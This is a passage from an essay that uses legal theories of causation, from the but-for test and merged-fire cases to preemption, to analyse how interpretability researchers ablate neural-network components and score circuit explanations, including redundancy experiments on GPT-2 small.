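Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, defended a strict version of this rule, under which the claimant must show that the wrongful aspect of the conduct, and not just the conduct as a whole, contributed to the harm. Wright (2003), in *Legal Responsibility*, explains the difference with a standard American example. Someone gives a loaded revolver to an eleven-year-old boy to deliver. The boy drops it on a friend's bare foot, and it goes off and wounds a third person. Neither injury would have happened if the boy had never received the revolver. But handing it over was negligent because it was loaded. If it had been unloaded, nobody would have been shot, but the friend's foot would still have been hurt. The negligence therefore caused the gunshot wound but not the foot injury.

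Robert Keeton, a judge and legal scholar, preferred to treat the whole conduct as the cause, then apply a separate rule limiting liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. In the revolver case, this gives the same result. Wright changes the case so that the two approaches give different results. The falling revolver doesn't go off, but it hurts the friend, who involuntarily pulls the trigger of his own pistol and wounds the third person. A gunshot wound is the kind of harm that made handing over the revolver risky, so Keeton's rule would impose liability, even though it made no difference that the revolver was loaded.

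Keeton could use a loose factual test because a second test followed it. An explanation audit usually has no second test, so if the auditor's test counts a whole sentence as a cause when only one word in it mattered, nothing later corrects the error.

It is less clear how consistently courts follow the stricter rule. Wright (2001) says in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that courts have clearly rejected Keeton's approach, but Moore reports that they excuse defendants on this ground only occasionally and inconsistently.

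Even when everyone agrees which aspect of the conduct was wrongful, it can remain unclear what to compare it with. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1899, a streetcar driver was travelling well above the borough's limit of eight miles an hour when a violent storm blew a chestnut tree down onto his car and injured him. He sued the borough for leaving the tree standing. The borough replied that his speed was to blame, since it had brought him under the tree at the moment it fell. Justice Fell called this argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical", and the driver won.

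The borough's argument is better than Fell allowed. If we change the speed to eight miles an hour and nothing else, the car has not yet reached the tree when the tree falls. By Robertson's steps, the speeding caused the injury. Moore answers that the accident depended on the man's exact speed, not on his speeding, because other speeds above the limit would also have spared him. That answer doesn't quite work, since obeying the limit would still have spared him.

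Fell's decision makes more sense as a comparison of many possible fast trips with many possible slow ones. He observed that the same thing could as easily have happened to a slow car, and that a high speed might have carried the driver to safety. By that comparison, speeding doesn't add to the danger and may even reduce it slightly, because a car at sixteen miles an hour spends half as long under any given tree as a car at eight. Moore lists a separate legal rule that fits this reasoning, under which courts deny liability when the conduct did not make the harm more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it. So "without the speeding" can mean this trip at a lawful speed or lawful trips in general, and speeding counts as a cause only under the first meaning.

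### Zero, average, random or matched?

Researchers face a similar choice when they ablate a component. In Mueller's agreement example, the replacement activation comes from "The managers", a prompt that differs from "The manager" only in number. This matched-input baseline works like the unloaded revolver, changing one aspect of the input and leaving the rest alone. It depends on a well-chosen pair. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. If a researcher replaces activations from a cheerful film review with those from an angry restaurant review, any effect could come from the change in sentiment or the change in topic.

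The other common baselines, which don't require a matched prompt, are zero, the component's average over general text (a mean baseline), and its value on a random, unrelated input (a resampled baseline).

A small example shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose a component has the value 3 whenever the subject is singular and 5 whenever it is plural, and that singular and plural subjects are equally common. Let $f(a)$ be the model's preference for "is" over "are" after "The manager" when the component has value $a$ and everything else stays the same. We can compare two possible networks:

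$$f_{\text{line}}(a) = 8 - 2a, \qquad f_{\text{threshold}}(a) = 2 - 4\max(0,\, a - 4).$$

In the threshold network, the component has no effect on a later neuron until the component's value exceeds 4. Both networks give a preference of 2 when the component is at 3 and −2 when it is at 5. Those are the only values it takes in ordinary use, so nobody could tell the networks apart under those conditions.

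| Baseline | Value put in | Fall in preference, line network | Fall in preference, threshold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Resampled | 3 or 5, equally often | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Matched input | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With a zero baseline, the component seems to work strongly against "is" in one network and to do nothing in the other. With a mean baseline, it seems to help in one and to do nothing in the other. These differences come entirely from how the networks respond to 0 and 4, which the component never produces. The resampled and matched baselines use only values it does produce, so they can't distinguish the networks.

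The matched and resampled baselines still differ by a factor of two because they measure different things. The matched baseline measures the effect of making this subject plural, while the resampled one measures the effect of making the component's value independent of the subject. Half the time, the random draw returns the original value. The difference is much like that between replacing the streetcar's speed on one trip and comparing whole ranges of trips.

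Mean and resampled baselines are easy to confuse, since both involve an average. A mean baseline averages the values and then runs the network once. A resampled baseline runs the network many times and then averages the results:

$$\text{mean: } f(a) - f(\mathbb{E}[a']), \qquad \text{resampled: } f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(a')],$$

where $a'$ is the component's value on a random input. The two agree whenever $f$ is a straight line, as in the first network. Real networks are full of thresholds and curves, so we shouldn't expect them to agree in general.

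Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero an unprincipled replacement value, except for units that are normally at zero. The main examples of such units are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. For these features, zero just means "absent". For other components, zero may be far outside the normal range.

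No baseline avoids strange combinations altogether. Even in the matched experiment, one component carries a value from "The managers" while others still carry values from "The manager", and the network may never produce that mixture by itself.

When researchers test a whole circuit, they apply the baseline to everything outside it, so the choice of baseline can matter even more. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance when they set the other heads to their average values on similar sentences with three unrelated names. Those averages still carried a good deal of information, such as the fact that the sentence was about people and objects, so the circuit had to supply only the rest. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation, whose details include the replacement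 value and whether researchers ablate components or the connections between them. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

That conclusion seems right, so a percentage alone is an incomplete result. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

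### How finely should we describe the effect?

The borough in *Berry* also argued that even if the speed didn't cause the accident, it made the injuries worse. Fell accepted that this might be true, but saw no way for a jury to separate the man's injuries from those he would have suffered at eight miles an hour. The borough had changed the effect from "an injury" to "an injury this severe", and describing the effect differently can change what counts as a cause.

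Some lawyers have tried to use this to repair the but-for test. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal statute for American states, recommends describing the harm in great detail. As Moore explains it, when two fires merge and destroy a house, we should ask whether, without the defendant's fire, the house would have burned down exactly where, when and how it did. It probably wouldn't have, because a single fire might have taken a little longer or started at a different wall, so each fire now passes the test.

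Moore objects that a description fine enough to remove every counterexample seems to make everything a cause of everything else. For example, the direction of the wind and the colour of the curtains also affected exactly how the house burned.

The test can also miss a real cause, even when we describe the effect in detail. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, describes pressing the button that sets an alarm clock without knowing that his wife has already pressed it. Her press set the alarm and his did nothing, but without hers, his would have made the alarm sound at the same time and just as loudly. However finely we describe the ringing, it would have happened without her press, so her press fails the test even though it was the cause. A detailed measurement of a network's output would miss a cause in the same way if two components sent identical signals.

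The numerical scores that researchers use are a version of the commentary's remedy. Almost any change to a network alters its output probabilities at least slightly, so nearly every component is a cause if we measure finely enough. If we look only at the final decision, such as which word the model chooses, most components aren't causes, because removing any one of them doesn't change the decision. Justice Scalia's baseball game can likewise be described by the winning margin or only by who won.

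Between those extremes, the choice of scale matters more than it might seem. When a model chooses between two words, its preference is usually a difference $m$ between their raw scores, and the probability of the first word is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Suppose that ablating a component lowers $m$ by 2. If $m$ was 6, the probability falls from about 0.998 to 0.982. If $m$ was 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the model switches words. The component contributed the same amount to the raw scores in both cases, but its effect on the probability was about thirty times larger in the second.

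A score also needs an alternative outcome. *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) argues that courts compare the claimant's actual outcome with a specific one in which the claimant fared better. The usual score for the agreement task makes the same kind of comparison, measuring how much higher the model scores "is" than "are". A component that raises both scores equally has no effect on the difference, even if it is the reason the model predicts a verb at all. It would affect the raw score of the right answer, which Mueller notes researchers can use alone when no single wrong answer stands out.

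Mueller tested what happens when only the effect changes. An earlier search had found a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, for continuing numbered lists, such as writing "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The effect in that search was the model's preference between two possible next words. The search found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not explain how the network computes it. Mueller reran the search with the same method, using the feature's activation as the effect.

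The new circuit contained components and connections missing from the old one. It had features for particular numbers in one layer, for runs of numbers in any order in the next, and for increasing runs in the layer after that. It also had features that respond to numbered citations, which Mueller suspects may only reflect the sample of text. This is some evidence for both sides of the legal argument, because defining the effect in more detail revealed real steps that the cruder definition had missed but also brought in features of doubtful relevance.

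Redefining the effect can rescue a causal conclusion. Robertson describes a 1928 Alabama case in which a company rented out a car with no brakes and the driver hit someone without ever touching the brake pedal. Neither the missing brakes nor the driver's failure to brake was a but-for cause, because either one alone would have led to the same collision. William Prosser, a leading tort scholar, proposed treating the injury as the loss of a lawsuit. If the car had had working brakes, the victim could have sued the driver successfully, so the company had destroyed a valuable claim. Robertson finds little academic support for the idea and even less in the courts, and a later edition of Prosser's own treatise dropped it. A researcher who tries one output measure after another until the favoured component shows an effect is doing something similar, with less justification.

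In an ordinary tort case, the claimant fixes the effect at the start by specifying the injury. An audit could also begin by specifying the effect. If a loan applicant complains about a refusal, the effect is the refusal, and a component that only trivially lowered the applicant's score needn't count as its cause. If the complaint is about the interest rate, which can vary continuously, a graded measure is appropriate.

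### Taking the baseline from a standard

Broadbent defines a legal cause by comparison. On this definition, a breach of duty causes a harm if it is a difference between what happened and the "legally appropriate" alternative in which the harm didn't happen. Judges choose the alternative as a matter of law, but whether the breach is a difference between the two is a matter of fact.

Broadbent's example shows that imagining unlawful conduct corrected doesn't always settle which alternative to compare it with. Suppose the law forbids being very drunk beside a road, and Jane is walking home drunk on the pavement when Richard's car swerves and hits her. Jane could have obeyed the law by being sober, in which case the car would still have hit her, or by being drunk in the pub, in which case it wouldn't have. Broadbent chooses the alternative in which Jane is still drunk on the pavement but Richard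 doesn't swerve, so only the swerve counts as a cause.

Wright, by contrast, insists that cause-in-fact is entirely a matter of evidence. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* Wright accepts that legal judgements about which conduct was wrongful shape the causal question, but treats them as a separate, earlier step. On both views, someone must make and defend a judgement before there is a fact to find. An auditor should likewise defend the baseline as a judgement and report the resulting number as a measurement.

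When a model's inputs or decisions have to meet a standard, that standard can supply the baseline. Suppose a nurse types a blood pressure of 210 when the reading was 120, and a hospital's model raises an alarm. To find out whether the mistake caused the alarm, the auditor should replace 210 with 120. Using the average blood pressure of the hospital's patients would instead show how this entry compares with a typical one. When the law forbids an employer to consider an applicant's sex, the natural comparison is the same application with the sex changed. Credit notices may compare an applicant with a reference applicant, which also requires choosing a baseline.

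Some standards, such as a rule that a lender must ignore postcodes, don't specify what should replace the original value. The auditor could try many other postcodes and report how often the decision changes, much as Fell considered many possible trips. That seems better than picking one, since a developer could choose a postcode that leaves the decision unchanged.

A neuron has no duty of care, so there is no value it ought to have had. Sometimes an auditor can instead apply the standard to the input and let the network compute the neuron's value. In the hospital example, the auditor runs the model with the correct reading of 120, records the neuron's activation, and puts it into the run with the mistaken reading of 210. If the alarm stops, the neuron was carrying the effect of the mistake. The baseline is then a value the neuron actually takes, and the auditor has a reason for choosing it.

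Much research on circuits has no faulty input to correct. "The Louvre is in" is not a corrected version of "The Colosseum is in", and no standard makes Paris a better comparison than Cairo. A comparison with Cairo might identify components that distinguish continents, which a comparison with Paris would miss. Researchers can only choose the contrast that interests them, state it as part of the claim, and check whether the result holds for other reasonable contrasts.

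## What happens to the scores when two causes were each enough?

Removing a component doesn't show whether it contributed to the output if something else would have produced the same output anyway, however carefully an auditor chooses the baseline. Courts faced this problem in a series of cases about fires started by locomotives. At first, some judges accepted the result of the but-for test. Later judges made an exception, and American lawyers were still arguing about its wording in the twenty-first century.

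### Fires that merged

In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1898), a railroad's fire joined a fire of unknown origin, and together they destroyed a yard. Either fire alone would have done the same damage at the same time. The trial judge concluded that "neither was the proximate cause of the injury", because the loss would have happened anyway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable. According to vLex, it treated the second fire as a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the defendant's negligence and the harm.

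Minnesota's courts took the opposite view in 1920. CaseBriefsCo's *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co* gives the claimant's account. A locomotive set fire to a bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the forest fires sweeping northeastern Minnesota arrived. The railroad denied this account, so the jury also needed a rule in case the fires had merged. The trial judge told them to hold the railroad liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage, and the state's highest court approved that instruction, according to Casebriefs.

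Wisconsin's Supreme Court returned to the problem seven years later in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (Owen, 1927). A locomotive's fire and a fire of unknown origin had merged 940 feet from the claimant's property and then destroyed it. Justice Owen declined to follow *Cook* and held the railroad liable for the whole loss. He reasoned that nobody could tell which fire had caused which part of the damage, and that if two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other, the victim would be left uncompensated.

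These are mostly reasons about who should pay. Owen was also willing to excuse the railroad if it could prove that lightning had started the other fire. A fire burns the same way whether lightning or a careless person started it, so that exception can't depend on what destroyed the property. Moore reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that courts now almost always impose liability even when the other sufficient cause was natural. The modern rule is easier to apply to a neural network, because none of the network's parts can be guilty of wrongdoing.

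### From "substantial factor" to section 27

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, turned the idea behind *Anderson* into a general test. Under its first two Restatements of Torts, conduct was a cause if it was a substantial factor in producing the harm. Moore calls this test circular and vague. A "factor in producing the harm" is just another name for a cause, so the test doesn't help jurors decide whether the railroad's fire was one. He thinks it gives acceptable answers about merged fires only because it is too vague to give wrong ones. Under the same Restatements, every but-for cause counted as substantial, so the rule was in effect to use the but-for test where it worked and intuition where it didn't.

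Such a loose phrase was also easy to misapply. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that lawyers have confused its use in the fire cases with its use in claims about toxic substances. In the fire cases, everyone knows each fire could have burned the property, but in toxic-substance cases the parties often dispute whether the exposure did anything at all. The Third Restatement dropped the test in 2010, and Garmisa (2021) reports that the Restatement's reasons persuaded the highest court in Massachusetts to return to the but-for test in most cases. Researchers risk the same circularity when they write that an attention head "plays an important role" in a behaviour without saying which experiment would prove them wrong.

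The Third Restatement states the but-for test in section 26 and adds a rule for merged fires in section 27. The Open Casebook reproduces section 27, which says that if each of several acts, without the others, would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm."

To apply the rule to a house that two fires destroyed, we first imagine that the second fire never happened. The house would then have burned with the first fire and survived without it, so the first fire is a cause. We then remove the first fire instead and test the second in the same way. Unlike the substantial-factor test, these steps can give an answer to someone who doesn't already have one. The rule settles only who counts as a cause. Sebok explains in *Damages* that it leaves the division of liability to a later part of the Restatement.

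### Scoring a model in which either part is enough

Suppose the toy model's output $Y$ is on whenever $A_1$ or $A_2$ is on, and both are on in the run to be explained. Then $v(\{A_1, A_2\})$, $v(\{A_1\})$ and $v(\{A_2\})$ are all 1, and only $v(\varnothing)$ is 0. Removing either component alone leaves the output on, but removing both turns it off.

An explanation that names only $A_1$ gets

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(\{A_1\}) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(\{A_2\}) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

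A score of 0 is the best possible value for sufficiency, but for comprehensiveness it means the explanation named nothing the output needed. An explanation that names both components gets the best value on both scores.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $A_2$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 0 | 1 |

Naming $A_1$ alone had the opposite result when $Y$ needed both components. If sufficiency is perfect and comprehensiveness is zero, the auditor knows that something outside the explanation can produce the output. The scores don't show whether that other cause was already active in the original run or was an idle backup that took over after the named component was removed.

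If each change removes only one component, the output never changes, so infidelity is a perfect 0 only when the attributions to $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 0. The best-scoring explanation is therefore that neither component had any effect, which is much the same conclusion the trial judge in *Cook* reached about the fires.

Redundancy also distorts comparisons between inputs. Suppose a heat map correctly ranks the only two parts of an image that matter. If the model needs both, the deletion score is $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. If either is enough, the score is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3$, which is worse, and reversing the ranking wouldn't improve it. So a heat map for a photograph of two dogs may score worse than one for a photograph of a single dog, just because one dog is still visible after the tester hides the other.

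Unlike single removals, denoising finds both causes. For $A_1$, it makes the comparison that section 27 requires, because $A_2$ is absent from both runs.

Denoising and section 27 can disagree when a cause needs help. Suppose the railroad's fire, $A_1$, could reach the house only because there was dry brush, $B$, along the track, while the other fire, $A_2$, needed no brush. The house burns if $A_1$ and $B$ are both present, or if $A_2$ is. A court applying section 27 removes the other fire but leaves the brush:

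$$v(\{A_1, B\}) - v(\{B\}) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

Denoising starts with the brush gone as well, so restoring $A_1$ alone has no effect. Removing $A_1$ by noising has no effect either, because $A_2$ is still there. A researcher who tries both on one component at a time will therefore miss $A_1$ and $B$. To use section 27 instead, the researcher would have to know which components are alternatives to $A_1$ and which ones work with it. A court usually knows this about fires and brush, but a researcher studying a network is often still trying to find it out.

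### Why Shapley values give one half either way

The Shapley value seems well suited to this problem because it averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components can be added. Suppose there are two components. If either is enough, the first one added turns the output on and gets all the credit. If both are needed, the second one does. Each component comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 1/2 in both cases.

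Writing out the average shows why the answers match:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A_1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A_1, A_2\}) - v(\{A_2\})\big].$$

The first bracket is the denoising effect of $A_1$ and the second is its noising effect. The two effects distinguish the models when taken separately, but their average doesn't. The table adds a third model, in which each component contributes half of the output.

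| Model | Noising effect of $A_1$ | Denoising effect of $A_1$ | Shapley value of $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Contributions add up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An explanation of a refused loan might assign half the responsibility to the applicant's low income and half to her short credit history. If the refusal required both problems, a better-paid job would get her the loan. If either problem was enough, the job would make no difference. The explanation is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether a better-paid job would help.

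We can tell the cases apart by subtracting the two single-removal effects from the effect of removing both components. The result is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ when either component is enough, $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ when the output needs both, and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$ when their contributions add up. But a network with a hundred components has 4,950 pairs to test, and the test would miss three components that are each enough, since removing any two of them changes nothing.

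In the toy models, the Shapley value gives credit to every cause, unlike single removals. But it is better understood as a way to divide credit for an output than as a test of how the causes worked together.

### Twenty people push a bus over a cliff

Section 27 applies only when each act would have been enough alone, so it doesn't cover cases where no act would have been. Such a case came before the UK Supreme Court after the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, when businesses claimed on insurance policies that covered losses from disease within a certain distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if a particular area had been free of Covid. In *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the court accepted that this was probably true but rejected their argument.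 It reasoned that the government had responded to all the cases in the country, so each case was a cause of the restrictions, and a business needed only one case within the distance set by its policy.

The UK Supreme Court borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff, although 13 or 14 would have been enough. The bus would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, and none of them could have moved it alone. If every cause had to pass the but-for test, nobody's pushing would have caused the bus to fall, which the court called absurd.

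Neither noising nor denoising identifies any one person as a cause here. Suppose that 14 of the twenty people were needed. Removing one person (noising) leaves 19, so the bus still falls, and restoring one person to an empty road (denoising) doesn't move the bus. The Shapley value is 1/20 for each person, but it would also be 1/20 if all twenty had been needed, or if any one of them could have done it alone.

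The scores for sets are no better. An explanation that names any 14 of the pushers gets a perfect sufficiency score, because those 14 can push the bus over. It also gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, because the remaining six can't. Every person it names passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test, since 13 people aren't enough. Yet the explanation leaves out six people who pushed just as hard. Wang and colleagues' original completeness test would detect the omission. If we remove one named person, the explanation predicts that the bus stays put, but the other 19 people still push it over.

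In neural networks, this arrangement may be more common than that of the merged fires. A neuron typically adds up many inputs and responds once the total passes some level, so small inputs can together exceed that level.

When there are many contributors, we also have to decide how small a contribution can be and still count as a cause. The court quoted Richard Wright's argument that someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood contributes to it, even though the law has good reasons not to hold that person liable. The judges rejected his view that this is purely a question of fact. They thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why we are asking, and in this case the purpose came from the insurance policy.

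They also rejected a compromise under which local cases would have counted only if they mattered enough compared with cases elsewhere. Nothing in the policies supported a threshold of 40%, 30% or any other share. A researcher who keeps only the components whose effects exceed some threshold has the same difficulty justifying the number. The purpose of the explanation could justify a threshold, but researchers who pick a convenient round number usually don't defend it well enough.

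### Two failures to act

Courts are less willing to find liability when the overlapping causes are omissions, meaning failures to do something. Moore reports that when two people each fail in a duty, and either failure would have been enough for the harm, courts usually hold neither liable. The car without brakes, whose driver never touched the pedal, is an example. If one of the sufficient absences is natural rather than a person's failure to act, courts never find liability.

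A safety filter could fail in the same way. Suppose it blocks a dangerous answer only if two detectors, $D_1$ and $D_2$, both fire. Neither fires, and the answer gets through. If $Y = 1$ means that the answer got through, then

$$Y = 1 - D_1 D_2,$$

which is 1 if either detector is off. An auditor who switches on one detector at a time sees no change. Mueller recommends switching inactive components on as well as switching active ones off, but that won't reveal either failure here unless the auditor switches on both detectors together.

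The arithmetic is the same as for the two fires, so no score based on it can reproduce the courts' distinction between acts and omissions. I expect that distinction to be hard to draw inside most networks, since a neuron with a value of −2 isn't doing any less than one with a value of 2. The filter is different, because its designers meant both detectors to fire. A court might hold neither person liable in a similar case, but the filter's auditor should report both failures, because repairing only one detector would leave the filter broken.

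### How often does this happen in real networks?

The UK Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases, if an event would have happened anyway without some earlier event, the earlier event did not cause it. Mueller doubts that researchers can assume the same about neural networks. In a simple example, two neurons both raise the activity of a third. Either one alone brings it close to its maximum, so the other adds little. Removing either neuron by itself therefore has little effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may discard both.

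The two neurons may do different jobs. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name countries. They might always fire together on a narrow set of questions and look redundant, but more varied questions would sometimes activate one without the other.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components could matter, because networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. In that case, the missing components would not be a random sample, and researchers would systematically underestimate some kinds of information.

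Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is common, such as engineers' ability to delete parts of trained models without much loss of performance. That evidence is indirect, because the deleted parts may have been doing nothing. He concedes that in 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found backups. He also accepts that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect and researchers can find them all.

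Whether contributions add up can depend on the measure. Suppose a model's raw score for one word minus its raw score for another is −4 without either of two components, and each component adds 8 to that difference.

| Components present | Preference in raw scores | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 12 | 0.99999 |

Each removal lowers the raw score by 8 points, so both components are easy to find. Removing one component lowers the probability by less than 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.98, so in probabilities the components look like the two fires, each of which was enough on its own. An auditor should therefore check the raw scores before deciding that a component had no effect. Checking them won't help in Mueller's example of a third neuron near its maximum, because the overlap occurs before the network computes any output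 scores.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, more confidently describes redundancy as ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks. Some common training methods are partly intended to produce it. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

Yetman argues that this is no great obstacle, because researchers can rerun a model as if they had a time machine. If a house burned down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, we could go back and prevent each in turn. If the house burned down both times, we would know that its destruction was overdetermined. That works only because we already know that at least one of the two burned the house. In a network with thousands of components, if removing either of two components alone changes nothing, usually neither did anything.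 Researchers would have to remove both together to show that they were redundant.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025. They looked for AND gates, OR gates and places where contributions add up, which they call ADDER gates. They compared three methods of finding circuits, first on a tiny network they built to contain each kind of gate. In its OR gate, two attention heads each contribute 1 to a total $x$, and the output is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which is 1 if at least one head is working and 0 if neither is.

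The standard noising version of each method missed at least one of the two heads. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and permanently drops any whose removal barely changes the output. It drops the first connection, which makes the second necessary, so it keeps the second. A court following this procedure would acquit whichever fire-setter it tried first, because the house would have burned anyway, and then convict the other, because it would treat the first fire as though it had never happened.

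EdgePruning learns a small set of connections to keep. It also found one of the two heads, and which one it found depended on its random starting values. EAP, which estimates the effect of removing each connection while the others remain in place, found neither head.

Chen and colleagues then ran the methods on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The first was the task in which John hands a drink to Mary. In the second, the model had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and in the third it had to follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". The researchers used noising and denoising together, and classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

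Chen and colleagues checked the sorting by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component, on the task about Mary and John. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, and considerably more at ADDER gates. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classed a connection as OR only if the noising search had already left it out.

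Chen and colleagues also built circuits from 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. Circuits from noising alone varied more than circuits from the combined procedure. With 5,000 connections on the Mary and John task, the average difference between a pair was larger under noising alone by 127 connections for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 509.5 for EdgePruning. The researchers attribute this to the arbitrary choice of one connection from each OR gate. That fits EAP's low figure, since EAP doesn't choose any connection from an OR gate. But part of EdgePruning's improvement may arise because its combined version averages two sets of results, which tends to reduce random variation whether or not the network contains OR gates.

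Removing the combined circuits from the model reduced its ability more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. We should expect this if the noising-only circuits had missed some redundant causes.

The faithfulness results are the most important for an auditor. With ACDC and EdgePruning, circuits found by noising alone were about as faithful as circuits that also included the OR connections noising misses. With EAP, the noising-only circuits did much worse, as we would expect from a method that misses every connection into an OR gate. Chen and colleagues list the near-equality under ACDC and EdgePruning as a limitation, because it makes it hard to show that their more complete circuits are better. The same thing happened in the toy model, where naming $A_1$ alone earned the same perfect sufficiency score as naming both components.

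These experiments don't quite supply what Mueller said was lacking. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and removing an OR connection had a small effect rather than none. Chen and colleagues measured effects on the model's output probabilities, so some of their OR gates might be ADDER gates if measured in raw scores. Their proofs also assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, which rules out cases like the fire that needed dry brush.

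The experiments also do not show how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections than ADDER ones. The sorting puts some ADDER connections in the wrong class when noising and denoising produce circuits of very different sizes, so Chen and colleagues kept the sizes equal. On all three tasks, ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which supports Mueller's view that effects are usually additive.

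Chen and colleagues found that on the Mary and John task, almost every OR gate combined attention heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect a repeated name feed into one later head that helps stop the model from answering "John". AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. If that pattern holds in other models, an auditor could begin by removing together the components that seem to do the same thing, instead of testing every possible pair.

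## What happens when one cause forestalls another?

If removing either of two attention heads alone leaves the output unchanged, both heads may have been producing it, or one may have been idle and taken over only when the other was removed. Courts distinguish between the equivalent situations. When two fires merge and burn down a house, both are causes, but a fire that arrives an hour after another has burned the house down is not. Faithfulness scores that rely on removal are the same in both situations, so they can't show whether an explanation should name one head or both.

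### The fire that came too late

The late fire is a case of preemption, and the but-for test gives the wrong answer here too. If either fire had been absent, the other would have burned the house, so neither passes the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore observes that our intuitions are as clear here as they are about merged fires, but this time we judge only the early fire to be a cause.

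Some courts preserve the but-for test by considering when the harm happened. Under this rule, for which Moore cites *Oxendine v. State*, a factor is not a cause if it delays the harm or leaves its timing unchanged. The early fire hastened the house's destruction, because the house would otherwise have stood for another hour, but the late fire did not.

The timing rule works only if the forestalled cause would have acted later. Broadbent's alarm clock is a counterexample, because without his wife's press, his own press would have made the alarm ring at the same moment. Philosophers also discuss "trumping" cases, such as one in which a major and a sergeant shout the order to advance at the same time, and the soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. If the major had kept quiet, the soldiers would have advanced just as soon. Moore accepts that the rule does not handle such cases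 adequately.

Timing helps even less with a neural network. A standard language model runs through the same layers for every word it produces, so a backup component can't produce the answer later than the component it replaces would have.

Writers on causation disagree about a harder case, in which a traveller sets out across a desert with a keg of water. One enemy secretly poisons the water, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, drains the keg. The traveller dies of thirst. It seems natural to blame the person who drained the keg, since the traveller never drank the poison, but draining it only took away water that would have killed him.

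Suppose the poison would have killed him in one day, and thirst takes three. If nobody had drained the keg, he would have died two days sooner. If nobody had poisoned it, he would still have died of thirst on the third day. Neither enemy hastened his death, so neither counts as a cause under the timing rule. To reach any other answer, we have to look at how he died. He died of thirst, which favours naming the person who drained the keg, at least if we want an account of what actually happened. A faithful explanation is also supposed to give that kind of account.

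### A backup in the toy model

We can add a backup, $B$, to the toy model. It switches on only if $A_2$ is on and $A_1$ is off:

$$Y = A_1 \text{ or } B, \qquad B = A_2 \text{ and not } A_1.$$

In the run being explained, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both on, so $B$ is off and only $A_1$ turns on the output. $A_1$ represents the early fire, $A_2$ the late fire, and $B$ the late fire reaching a house that is still standing.

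| Components kept ($S$) | Backup $B$ | Output $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A_1$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $A_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

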